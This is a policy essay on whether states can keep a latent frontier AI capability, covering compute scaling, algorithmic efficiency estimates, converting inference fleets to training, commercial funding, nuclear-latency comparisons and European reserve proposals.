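A state with 3 per cent of the leader's computing power isn't limited to a model that is 3 per cent as good, because each further gain in capability takes a multiple of the previous computing power. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which uses the same approach as the Epoch Capabilities Index but a different scale, express this as

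C = k · ln F + b

where C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimate k at about 0.17. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the frontier rises by about 0.55 a year.

If a state and the leader use equally good methods, b is the same for both and the gap between their best possible models is k · ln(1/r). After two years without new chips, the state's share of 3.3 per cent gives a gap of 0.57, or about a year of progress at the frontier. Its best possible model would still be better than anything anyone could have trained when the state stopped, by about as much as GPT-5 was better than GPT-4.5.

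This makes stopping look much less damaging than the share does. The state falls behind by roughly six months for each year it stops, though the estimate of k comes from only three families of Meta's Llama models. The lag after two years ranges from nine to 15 months, depending on the family. The calculation also assumes an up-to-date team, which a state that has stopped training models will struggle to keep.

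### Why estimates of the saving differ so much

Researchers disagree widely about how quickly better methods reduce the computing power needed for training. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimate a reduction of about 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American AI safety group, gives 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. The state's margin doubles in 13 months at the lowest of these rates and in two months at the highest.

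The estimates differ partly because they cover different stages of training. The older estimate of threefold covers only pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage. MIRI's estimate also covers the later stages, in which developers have recently made large gains by teaching models to reason before they answer.

MIRI also measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly others reach a given level with less computing power once one developer has reached it. Followers have an easier job than the leader because they know the goal is achievable and can learn from the leader's model. This measure is more relevant to a state that has stopped, since that state will always be a follower. The catch-up figures are larger, but they don't mean that the frontier itself is advancing that fast.

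The data are also thin, because companies often keep their training compute secret. MIRI's estimates for individual capability levels range from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one critic argued that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, were driving the result. When the author removed both models, the higher estimate fell from about 57-fold to 44-fold and the lower one stayed at 16-fold. The critic withdrew that objection but still thought the method exaggerated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune their models for benchmarks. Even so, both the critic and the author thought a fall of about 13-fold over the following year was quite likely.

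Ho, Denain and colleagues face a related problem. They calculate the yearly saving as e^(Δb/k), where Δb is the yearly improvement in methods, so a small change in k changes the result a lot. Their estimate is fourfold with one Llama family and 20-fold with another, and the full range of uncertainty runs from onefold to 50-fold.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues raise a more serious difficulty for a stopped state. The best new methods may save much more computing power on large training runs than on small ones. They compared the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with the older LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest standard, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. They then extrapolated to the computing power that notable models typically used by 2023, which is well below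 that of the largest runs. At that scale, they attribute most of the savings they can account for since 2012 to the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. On very small runs, they find that methods may have improved only about 20-fold in ten years, or 1.3-fold a year.

If this is right, a state whose cluster stays the same size gets less from new methods than a leader whose clusters keep growing. But the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million weights, and Epoch AI points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Epoch AI suspects that better training data also explain much of the progress. A state could use better data on an old cluster, but good data are expensive, and the leading companies spend billions of dollars on them.

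Epoch AI's best guess is that the saving is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. The exact figure affects how quickly a state's ability grows, but it grows anywhere in that range, because any saving of more than about 9 per cent a year makes up for even a pessimistic rate of chip failure.

### Running models gets cheaper and dearer

The same split between ability and place appears in inference. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) studied the cost of running models on tests of science, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. The paper attributes about threefold of this to better software and model design, and the rest to cheaper hardware and stronger competition between providers. A state that runs models on its own old chips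 benefits only from the improvements in software and model design.

Over the same period, the cost of running the newest models rose three- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger and generated more text before answering. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles. Each year, an old cluster can therefore do a fixed job more cheaply but can run the best available model for fewer people.

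### Following the leaders at a distance

A state can also keep up by using other developers' models. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, citing an analysis by Emberson. At the frontier's recent pace, a four-month lag is about five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a seven-month lag is about eight, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

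A state that downloads each new open-weight model stays about four months behind, however long ago it stopped training its own. If it instead relied on models trained on its own cluster, it would fall further behind every year. On the six-months-a-year estimate above, a state that started level with the leader could, after about eight months, download a better model than it could train. From then on, its cluster would be more useful for adapting and running other developers' models than for training new ones.

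Followers stay close partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97 per cent of BERT's capabilities and took 3 per cent as much computing power to train. The 3 per cent excludes the computing power used to train BERT itself, which a follower does not have to supply.

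However, a developer that has only its own models can use distillation to make them smaller and cheaper, but not to reach a higher level of capability. That requires a stronger model to distill from, which a state that has stopped can get only if somebody else keeps developing stronger models.

### What could cut a follower off

Companies that release open-weight models could stop, to protect their income or because a government told them to. Companies that sell access to closed models can look for customers who collect outputs in bulk and block them. Johannes Späth, a researcher at the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, thinks this contest between protecting and copying frontier models will decide whether other states can stay close (Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*). He says open models close the gap within months, which he calls a rubber-band effect, but he doesn't measure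 it.

Governments can also restrict what a follower needs to train its own models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign policy institute, told Reed (2026) that the United States could withhold chips and AI coding agents from a rival project. He thinks engineers without those agents would work much more slowly, while the leading companies kept using and improving theirs.

Secrecy about methods would also hurt a state that had stopped, but publication may not be enough if the methods only work at a large scale. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, published by Epoch AI, a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances took a lot of computing power to develop and test. A state could read about such a method but lack a cluster large enough to check whether it had copied the method correctly.

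### Nuclear forces face a moving standard too

Nuclear forces also have to keep up with rivals, because their launchers must survive an attack and their missiles must get past the enemy's defences. Suppose a state has 40 warheads and expects half to survive a first strike and 80 per cent of the survivors to get through, so that 16 would arrive. If the enemy improves until only a quarter survive and half of those get through, five would arrive, even though the state can still build everything it could before.

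A latent state that wants to deter a well-armed enemy would therefore have to keep its missile technology and its plans for protecting launchers up to date, as well as storing its plutonium.

But the standard rises much faster in AI, and falling behind it matters more. An enemy usually needs years to design, build and install better radars and interceptors for missile defence, while the lead in AI has been changing hands about every seven weeks. A nuclear force can also lose much of its effectiveness and still deter, since even five warheads that got through would destroy five cities. A network's defenders have less room for error because an attacker may need to find only one weakness that they missed.

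A rival's growth doesn't weaken a state's nuclear arsenal unless it makes the weapons easier to destroy or intercept. If the rival doubles its stockpile but gets no better at finding launchers, the state's warheads can do as much damage as before. In AI competition, by contrast, a rival's improvement is often a threat in itself.

AI might eventually make the nuclear standard change faster too. Späth reports that an American AI system helped planners choose more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours in February 2026. If similar systems became good at tracking mobile launchers, a latent nuclear state's plans could go out of date much faster. Finding submarines, which many nuclear forces rely on, would be a considerable step beyond choosing targets on land.

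### Which purposes need the frontier?

For many government jobs, a fixed level of ability is enough. Translation, sorting tax records and answering routine questions don't get harder because another country has a better model. The same is true of some military work. Späth describes an American army system that uses maintenance records to predict which vehicles will break down, so that commanders can send spare parts in advance. A system that does this well today will keep doing it well as long as someone updates it for new equipment.

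In other jobs, the state faces an opponent who is also improving. Cyber defence is the clearest case. Image recognition in a drone can start as a fixed job and become a contest when the enemy changes its camouflage. A state that wants to build the world's best model, or to stop a rival from getting a decisive lead, needs to be at the frontier by definition.

Späth argues that the United States and China need frontier models because they are competing for global dominance, while other states can manage with "strategically sufficient" AI. This is plausible for most government work, but a small state's banks and power grid can face the same attackers as America's. Such a state needs defences close to the frontier, even if it could never build a frontier model.

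Research falls somewhere in between. Leicht gives the example of an American AI system that identifies a useful new material a few months before European researchers do. If a product made with the material takes 24 months to produce, the Europeans' delay hardly matters. He expects the delay to matter more if automated factories shorten production, or if the leader patents the discovery first and uses what it learns from each product to improve the next.

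A state that decides it does need the frontier will find it expensive to return. Leicht estimates that a group of American allies would have to spend about $500 billion over four years to build a competitive frontier model, using roughly 3 million Nvidia B200-generation chips. He expects each six months of delay to add about $100 billion.

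## Does commercial business keep the capacity alive?

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to pay for most of his allied project because private investors won't. The leading AI companies, by contrast, get much of their money from customers who want to use the models now. A state with such companies might keep its AI capacity alive at little public expense just by letting them do business.

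Nuclear latency has had commercial support too. Japan's utilities paid British and French companies to separate the 34.5 tonnes of plutonium that Japan still owns in Britain and France. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) sets out the usual account of how a civil industry helps a would-be weapons programme. The industry trains physicists and engineers, its reactors make plutonium as a by-product, and an enrichment plant built for reactor fuel can go on to make bomb material. Nuclear and AI capacity still differ greatly in how much commerce pays for, and in which parts.

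### Do civil reactors lead to bombs?

If civil business preserves the ability to build a bomb, countries with civil nuclear programmes might be expected to build bombs more often. Researchers disagree about whether they do.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that countries receiving peaceful nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed, especially if they also faced security threats. The study used more than 2,000 bilateral agreements signed from 1950 to 2000. Even help that most people consider harmless, such as training scientists, raised the odds. Fuhrmann's doctoral dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, explains that peaceful help builds up equipment and expertise that can also be used for weapons, which first tempts a government to explore a bomb and later makes one easier to build.

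The dissertation also describes an earlier, conflicting result. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig found that sensitive help, such as bomb designs or a reprocessing plant, made countries more likely to acquire weapons, but he found no such effect for ordinary civil aid. Fuhrmann suspected that Kroenig had measured ordinary aid badly.

Miller looked at power reactors instead of agreements. For each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether it had a power reactor and whether it began pursuing nuclear weapons the following year.

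| Country's position that year | Chance of starting a weapons programme | Country-years |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 0.25% | 5,606 |
| Power reactor operating | 0.17% | 592 |
| None operating or under construction | 0.20% | 5,418 |
| One operating or under construction | 0.51% | 780 |

Working reactors seem to make a weapons programme slightly less likely, but the 0.17 per cent figure rests on a single case out of 592. If reactors under construction are also counted, the result reverses and the risk more than doubles. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

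Countries that build reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which would help them build bombs even without reactors. After Miller controlled for this, having a reactor in operation or under construction multiplied the odds of starting a weapons programme by 1.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Basic industrial capacity multiplied them by about seven. Among countries that pursued weapons after 1954, four of the nine with nuclear energy programmes got them, compared with three of the eight without. Miller's data are evidence against a large effect, but there are too few cases to rule out a moderate one.

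The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Fuhrmann mostly measured the spread of skills and equipment, while Miller measured a working industry. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed nuclear power agreements but never began building a reactor. Miller thinks a working industry restrains governments because it gives foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors more to watch, and gives other countries supplies they can cut off. When he wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, so most countries with nuclear power would have risked their electricity supply by pursuing a bomb.

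Both accept that a civil programme increases technical ability, which is what matters for latency. Miller adds that the trade that preserves an ability can also give a country more to lose by using it. Japan's agreements with its nuclear suppliers have that effect, and a country whose AI industry runs on imported chips would be in a similar position.

### Who pays for reprocessing?

Commercial support for nuclear latency is weakest at plutonium separation, the step that matters most for a bomb. Customers want electricity, and ordinary reactors can generate it with fresh uranium, without separated plutonium.

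If the Rokkasho plant ran at full capacity for all 40 planned years, it would process 32,000 tonnes of spent fuel at an estimated cost of 15.6 trillion yen, or about $3,300 per kilogram of fuel. On the company's plan for fiscal 2030, each tonne yields about 8 kilograms of plutonium, so the plutonium would cost roughly $410,000 per kilogram if we give the recovered uranium no value. The plant has never run at full capacity, so the real figure would probably be higher.

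A utility that only wanted fuel would buy uranium rather than reprocess spent fuel. A 2016 law requires Japanese utilities to pay into a public body that commissions reprocessing, and they recover the money from their customers. Miller notes that enrichment and reprocessing are hard to justify economically for small nuclear programmes. The Rokkasho reprocessing plant therefore depends on the policy continuing. But unlike market revenue, the levy continues even when nobody wants the product, and it has kept the plant going through 27 postponements.

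### How AI customers pay for new chips

AI companies are now spending on a different scale. In April 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, according to the French trade publication ActuIA (2026). The next month it agreed to rent Colossus 1, a cluster in Memphis, from SpaceX, which had bought the cluster's builder, xAI, in February. The site offers more than 300 megawatts of computing capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026).

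Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month in rent until May 2029, with a discount at the start, according to Basenor's *Anthropic Will Pay SpaceX $1.25B/Month for AI Compute* (2026). The full rate comes to $15 billion a year, about half of Anthropic's annualized revenue in April. By comparison, the whole Rokkasho project, excluding construction, costs an average of about $2 billion per year of planned operation.

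The price is oddly high. It works out to about $7.80 per chip-hour if $15 billion a year covers 220,000 chips running around the clock. A B200 rented for $5.65 an hour in August, and many of the chips in Memphis are older H100s. Anthropic may be paying extra to get so many chips at once, or the payments may cover part of Colossus 2, a newer cluster to which the companies plan to extend the deal.

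Customers pay for each new generation of chips through such rents. At $5.65 an hour, less about 20 cents for electricity, a B200 in constant use earns its owner roughly $48,000 a year. The chip and its share of the server cost $75,000, which the owner recovers in about 19 months, or about two years and eight months if customers use the chip only 60 per cent of the time. Staff, buildings and interest would lengthen both periods. Once the owner has recovered these costs, further earnings can go towards the chip's successor.

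Companies borrow, raise money from investors and order new chips years ahead, before the old ones have paid for themselves. Nvidia expects about $1 trillion in orders for its AI systems through 2027, according to *From Chips to Grids*, a study by interface, a European technology policy think tank. This commercial support is strong but fragile. If revenue grew more slowly than investors expect, companies would cut their orders for new chips long before the existing ones stopped working. The state would keep its existing AI capability for some years but would quickly lose its place at the frontier.

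Governments can also fund AI data centres that have few customers. The European Union wants up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced AI chips each, and the think tank interface has warned that the debate pays too little attention to whether they will have enough users. A gigafactory with too few users would depend on policy much as Rokkasho does, except that someone would have to replace most of its equipment every few years.

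### Turning an inference fleet into a training cluster

Most countries with AI data centres will use them mainly for inference. Whether these data centres also provide a latent ability to train models depends first on their chips. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's tensor processing units can do both jobs. Amazon's Inferentia, Meta's MTIA and Groq's chips are built for inference, and the think tank interface describes them as tailored to parts of that work or to particular families of models. A state couldn't turn them into a useful training cluster by changing the software.

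Ordinary data centres are even less useful. Their general-purpose processors sit in cabinets that draw about 5 to 15 kilowatts and are mostly cooled with air. AI cabinets draw 30 to 120 kilowatts and increasingly need liquid cooling. A country with a large cloud industry may therefore have very little it could convert to AI use.

Suitable chips may still have too little memory for training. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a server with eight H100s, which has 640 gigabytes, can run it comfortably. Training usually takes about 16 bytes per weight, or about 1,120 gigabytes in total, because the chips also have to store the latest adjustments to the weights and a running record of earlier ones. That is more than the server can hold, so engineers spread the extra data over many servers, which then have to exchange it constantly.

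The network between the servers is usually the bigger obstacle. Suppose 128 of these servers train the model together, each on different text. After every step they combine their adjustments, and with the standard method each server sends about twice the size of the adjustments, or 280 gigabytes. In a cluster built for training, a server might send 400 gigabytes a second, so this takes 0.7 seconds. A server installed for inference might have a single link that carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, so the same transfer takes 22 seconds.

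The calculation itself is much quicker than that. If each step covers 4 million tokens, the 6ND rule gives

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹⁸

calculations. At 400 trillion a second per chip, which is realistic for an H100 in training, 1,024 chips need about four seconds. On the slow network they would be calculating for less than a fifth of the time.

An owner can fix this by installing faster switches, network cards and cables. Ordering, fitting and testing them probably takes months. Engineers can also have the servers combine their adjustments less often, though this may make the model worse.

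A third option is to use the fleet only for the later stages of training. Much of the computing in those stages is spent generating the model's attempts at tasks, which separate groups of chips can do just as they would serve separate users. A smaller cluster with a fast network then updates the weights. An inference fleet is therefore more useful for training than it was when pretraining took nearly all the computing, provided the state already has a good model to start from.

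No one seems to have publicly documented converting a national inference fleet to training, so the time it would take is largely guesswork. The Colossus 1 deal gives some idea of the time needed at a site that already has a training network. Anthropic expected to have all of the site's more than 220,000 GPUs within a month, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) says the capacity is for both training and inference. Moving such a site back to full-time training would probably take days or weeks. A fleet scattered over many small sites with slow links between them might never make a good cluster for pretraining.

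### Which customers would lose service?

How much research computing a company gains by converting its serving fleet depends on how it already divides its computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to research and training and $2 billion to serving users. Most of the research money went to experiments and other development work rather than the final training runs of released models. If OpenAI had moved its entire serving fleet to research that year, it would have gained 40 per cent more computing for research but lost the sales that helped pay for it.

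The share used for serving has probably risen since then, as revenue has grown. But a leading developer already uses much of its fleet for research, so an emergency conversion to training would add less capacity than its full fleet could provide. A country that only hosts inference would gain far more proportionally, because it starts with almost no training.

If a government took over the Colossus site, Anthropic's users would lose some of their access. Anthropic used the new capacity from the Colossus deal to relax its limits. According to ActuIA, it doubled the amount that paying subscribers could use its coding tool, Claude Code, in each five-hour period and removed peak-hour caps on two subscription plans. After a takeover, Anthropic would probably bring those limits back first and protect its largest business contracts for as long as it could.

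In a smaller country, one fleet of AI chips might serve hospitals, banks and the tax office along with everyone else. To train its own model, the government would have to decide which of them to cut off, probably during the crisis that made it want the model. A government can take plutonium out of storage without interrupting other services.

### Foreign models and foreign owners

Engineers who serve a foreign model learn how to keep chips running, share them between users and cut the cost of each answer, but not how to choose training data or what to do when the error jumps halfway through a training run. A country can therefore have a busy and profitable AI industry and still lack the people who hold most of the tacit knowledge.

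Domestic developers help preserve this capacity, but they haven't kept other countries at the frontier. Leicht values companies such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere for the talent they have gathered. He would spend around $25 billion to buy out about half of the sector in the countries he has in mind. But he would not build his project around any existing company, because none has come close to the leaders and he thinks the best researchers have lost faith in them.

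Foreign owners can also change their plans. OpenAI paused its British data-centre project in April 2026, citing electricity costs and uncertain regulation, and soon pulled back from an investment in Norway. The owners' governments can also intervene. Leicht describes how the United States used export controls in 2026 to shut down Claude Fable 5, then the leading model, over domestic cybersecurity concerns. The interruption didn't last, as newer versions have since come out, but he thinks American officials barely considered the effect on their allies.

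AI data centres often belong to foreign companies. The French company Mistral has committed €1.2 billion to an AI cluster in Sweden, where low-carbon electricity is relatively cheap. Sweden will have the building and the power supply, but Mistral will have the engineers and the models, and American companies generally design the most advanced chips. The Swedish government could send police to the site, but Mistral could delete the model weights and disable the passwords from Paris. A government that hasn't arranged rights over such a site in advance may control little more than its electricity supply.

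### When a competitor pays more

The market can also move computing power away from a developer that a state might want to preserve. Leicht argues that companies near the frontier see no business case for being second-best, and cites xAI, which he says is renting its computing power to Anthropic instead.

xAI did rent out a very large cluster to a competitor with more customers, but "instead" goes too far, because xAI apparently kept training. It moved its own training to the newer Colossus 2, according to a blog by Basenor, a weak source because the company mainly sells accessories for Tesla cars. IDC is more cautious than Leicht and says the owner is starting to sell capacity to other AI companies rather than keep the site for its own models.

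This makes little difference to the United States, because the chips are still in Tennessee and an American company is using them. It would matter much more to a country with a single national developer. If that developer leased its main cluster to a foreign company for three years, the country's total chips and megawatts would stay the same, but its own engineers would have fewer chips to practise on. The developer might also need the lease income to stay solvent.

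### Why commercial use makes restraint hard to verify

Widespread commercial use creates another problem for a state that wants others to believe it is holding back. Scholars of arms control distinguish two features of dual-use technology, which has both civil and military uses. One is how easily an outsider can tell the two uses apart. The other is how widely the technology is used, because inspectors who inspect a widely used technology also learn about much else.

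Warships were easy to tell from merchant ships, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 didn't need inspections. Civilian and military uses of nuclear plants are harder to tell apart, because the same equipment can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear technology is confined to a few places and purposes, so governments can let inspectors in without revealing much about the rest of their armed forces or economy. When West German officials discussed inspections under the future NPT in 1967, they worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they didn't mention any risk to security beyond the civil nuclear programme.

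By contrast, several rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. By the 1980s, armed forces and businesses both relied on satellites for many kinds of work, and a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also sabotage one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a complete ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that inspections close enough to help could expose too much.

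AI has the same two problems. Chips used to answer customers' questions can also be used to train a model or plan a military operation, and the building looks the same from the outside in each case. To find out how the chips were being used, an inspector might have to examine the software and the data passing through it, which could include bank records, company secrets and military work. The more a state relies on ordinary business to keep its AI capacity alive, the more of these secrets an inspection would put at risk.

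A limit on large training runs may be easier to check than a limit on military uses of AI. Large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power. According to interface, their power capacity grew from about 13 megawatts in 2019 to an estimated 280 to 300 megawatts for Colossus in 2025, about as much as 250,000 European households use. Chips also exchange data in different patterns during training and inference, so an inspector might learn something about which is happening from the network traffic, without reading its contents. But the company would have to let a foreign inspector attach equipment to its network, and the later stages of training, when chips mostly generate text, would look a lot like serving customers.

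## Can a state hold frontier AI capacity in reserve?

A country with busy data centres has chips and engineers, but its government can't count on getting either in a crisis unless it has made arrangements beforehand. Guy Ward-Jackson, an analyst at the Tony Blair Institute, and Keegan McBride, a lecturer at Oxford, propose such arrangements for Europe in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (2026). They call the idea "AI latency" and take it from nuclear strategy, where their clearest example is Japan.

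They think Europe can't afford to compete at the frontier. But relying only on American models would leave Europe with no fallback if it lost access to them. Under their plan, Europe would keep using the best foreign models in normal times while maintaining the ability to build a "good enough" model of its own quickly.

### The European plan

The plan has five elements:

- a flagship programme, based in a permanent lab, that repeatedly adapts the leading open-weight models and distils smaller models from them
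- shared computing power and valuable datasets on European soil, enough for serious pretraining
- people in Europe who between them know every stage of the work, from preparing data to testing and running a model
- governments that buy some open-source AI and routinely practise switching from one model provider to another
- an agreed trigger for moving from peacetime work to building a full-scale general-purpose model

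Ward-Jackson and McBride would start with a few willing countries rather than wait for all of Europe to agree. Each country would need a national organisation skilled in open models. France's might be Mistral, and Britain's might be an enlarged AI Security Institute.

Their working example of the flagship programme is SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asian languages from the state-backed AI Singapore. Its engineers start with open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. They continue the pretraining on more text, then fine-tune the model by training it on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. Because others have already paid for the original training, Singapore can build useful models without trying to compete with American or Chinese labs.

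SEA-LION is good evidence that a small state can keep a team in practice and move it from one base model to another. It is much weaker evidence for the emergency part of the plan, because adapting Qwen doesn't show that the same engineers could quickly train a full-scale model from scratch. Ward-Jackson and McBride give no budget or timetable for doing so.

The trigger is probably the hardest element to agree on. Proponents want an equivalent of Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which members treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Sudden export restrictions, diverging regulations or an interruption of service to critical sectors could set it off. Proponents fear that without agreed thresholds, governments would still be arguing when they needed to act.

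The American shutdown of Claude Fable 5 a month after they published shows how difficult this would be. The shutdown was sudden and affected allies, so it would seem to qualify. But access came back, and a coalition that had started converting data centres on the first day might have disrupted its own services unnecessarily. Diverging regulations raise the opposite problem, since they build up over years and no single day looks like an emergency. A staged trigger would suit both cases better. Governments could switch to stored models within days and begin a large training run only if the cutoff lasted for, say, three months.

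### Compete, import or follow?

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht doesn't mention the latency proposal, but he rejects this kind of middle course as a national strategy. He argues against backing a "fast-follower", a developer that stays a steady few months behind the leaders. If the United States keeps the best models to itself and those models are decisive, he argues, a second-best model won't make up for lacking them. Followers would also find it harder to keep up, because they couldn't distil or even study models they had no access to. If the United States keeps selling access, he thinks a country is better off buying the models and spending its money on using them well.

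That leaves competing at the frontier as the only serious form of sovereignty. Leicht's estimate of $500 billion over four years includes $275 billion to $300 billion for chips and data centres and about $65 billion for staff. Another $80 billion would go on keeping the support of voters and host regions, with measures such as electricity subsidies, which he calls "effectively a package of bribes". These are his rough guesses, and some are inconsistent. He allows $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5 million to $8 million a year each, but four years of pay at those rates would total $3 billion to $4.8 billion.

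Leicht would protect the project with what he calls a coercion shield. If the United States stopped selling it chips, the allies would withhold things that American chip companies need, such as the Dutch lithography machines that print the finest circuits. He thinks the project might deploy a frontier model within two years of its launch if all went well. He doesn't expect governments to attempt any of this, and he accepts that some readers will take the price as proof that the project would never work.

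Leicht's argument against followers is strongest for jobs in which the state faces an improving opponent. It leaves out many intermediate cases. A supplier might cut a country off for three months, or restrict only its newest models, and a hospital that lost its usual model in those months would need a working replacement, whether or not it was at the frontier. Leicht concedes part of this, saying that followers are useful where the frontier doesn't matter and that governments should encourage them if they can do so through ordinary economic policy.

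In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht recommends that most countries import frontier AI and that their governments negotiate long-term framework agreements with the major developers. He distinguishes three risks. A supplier might raise its prices, which a country can guard against by making sure it can switch to another. A supplier might also ration its service because it wants the chips for something else, so he suggests buying from data centres in several countries and having some at home. Finally, a supplier might cut the country off completely. He doesn't think anyone can fully remove that risk, but he would run the most sensitive government work in secure domestic data centres and keep a developer behind the frontier, such as Mistral, in business as a joint fallback for European allies.

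Leicht's position is closer to the latency proposal than *The Moonshot* suggests. Under both, Europe would use foreign models from day to day and keep a weaker European alternative. They differ mainly in how much to spend on the alternative and what to expect from it.

Leicht also says that "you can't stockpile AI capability". This is true of AI as a service, because a country can't store next year's answers the way it stores oil. But it can store both the weights and the chips, and use them to produce the answers itself.

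*Europe 2031*, a scenario by a group of investors, AI researchers and policy analysts, recommends that Europe host 15 per cent of the world's AI computing by 2031, in partnership with American cloud companies, in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. Frederike, who writes a newsletter on European AI policy, has criticised the proposal and puts the power needed at 55 gigawatts, up from about 2 today. Data centres drawing that much power continuously would use more electricity in a year than Germany used in 2024. In the scenario, Washington later rations Europe's access anyway because chips are scarce. Frederike concludes that a guarantee is worthless if it lasts only while Washington loses nothing by honouring it.

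The same objection applies to Leicht's framework agreements. A contract can specify compensation, but it can't provide a model during a cutoff. Frederike doesn't recommend a particular alternative, but notes that Europe could train smaller models or adapt open-weight ones, and that nobody can recall published weights. Those weights lose their value only if frontier models keep pulling ahead, which Frederike regards as an open question.

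### Four ways to hold a reserve

A government that wants a fallback could store chips, secure a legal right to commercial ones, keep a small team training models, or obtain model weights. The table lists downloaded weights separately from escrowed ones, which a third party holds and releases only on agreed conditions.

| Reserve | What decays | What activation takes | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
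| Chips in storage | Speed relative to new chips; warranties and software support | A building with power, cooling and a fast network; months if these aren't ready | The supplier or its government, before delivery |
| Right to call up commercial chips | The arrangement, as owners sell sites or change equipment | Days or weeks at a training site; probably months for an inference fleet | The owner, the owner's government or a court |
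| Small team that trains continuously | Skills, if the training stops | Far more chips than the team normally uses | Rival employers; suppliers of chips and coding models |
| Downloaded weights | Knowledge of recent events; place behind the frontier | Chips for inference; hours or days if they are already running | Nobody, once the state has a copy |
| Escrowed weights | The same, if the developer stops depositing new models | Proof that the conditions hold, then chips for inference | The developer, its government or the escrow agent |

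Stored chips look most like stored plutonium. Their advantage over other reserves that need hardware is that an export ban can't take them away once they have arrived. But a state could get the same protection by running the chips, and it would also earn money and train operators. Storing them unused makes sense only for a modest stock of spares, in case a cutoff also stops deliveries of replacement parts.

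A call-up right works like a government's power to requisition merchant ships in wartime. The owners buy new chips at their own expense, so the hardware stays modern without public spending. The weakness is that a foreign owner could lock the government out from abroad. To be of much use, the agreement would need to give the state its own administrator access, oblige local staff to keep working and list in advance which customers lose service first. The state would also need to test the arrangement, for example with a yearly drill in which the operator hands over a few thousand chips for a weekend. This would reveal problems such as missing passwords and slow network links in time to fix them.

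Unlike the other designs, a small team keeps people who know the current methods because they have used them recently. At the top of Leicht's pay range, 150 senior researchers would cost $1.2 billion a year, and a team that only had to build good-enough models could probably manage with fewer and lower-paid people. Some faults appear only in the largest training runs, so a team that trains a modest model every few months will still meet unexpected problems in its first large run. The team may also lose access to AI tools. Leicht notes that Anthropic already limits the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models.

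Downloaded weights are by far the cheapest of the four and the quickest to activate. A state that saves every good open-weight model as it appears, along with the software to run it, would be about four months behind the frontier on the day of a cutoff. It would then fall further behind unless developers in other countries kept publishing.

Escrow could in principle give a state a copy of the closed model it already uses. Software buyers have long made similar arrangements in case a supplier goes bankrupt. A frontier developer has much more to lose than those suppliers, because a single leak would give away its most valuable product. Its government could also forbid the deposit, or block the release when the state needed the model. An encrypted copy on the state's soil only helps if the state can get the key without approval from anyone in the developer's country.

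The designs work best together. Stored weights cover the first weeks of a cutoff, called-up chips run the model at national scale, and the team updates it and starts on a successor if the cutoff lasts. To stay at the frontier, though, the state also has to keep buying computing power at the leader's pace.

### What would a constant share cost?

Suppose the leading developer has a stock of computing power K, and a state wants to hold a constant share s of it. The state's target is s·K. If the leader expands at a rate g, the target grows by g·s·K a year, and if the state's own chips fail at a rate d, it loses another d·s·K. To keep its share it therefore has to add new computing power at a yearly rate of

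(g + d) · s · K

The price of computing falls over time, which helps. If it starts at P₀ and falls at a rate p, and the leader's stock starts at K₀, the state's spending rate after t years is

(g + d) · s · K₀ · P₀ · e^((g − p)t)

The bill rises whenever the leader expands faster than prices fall.

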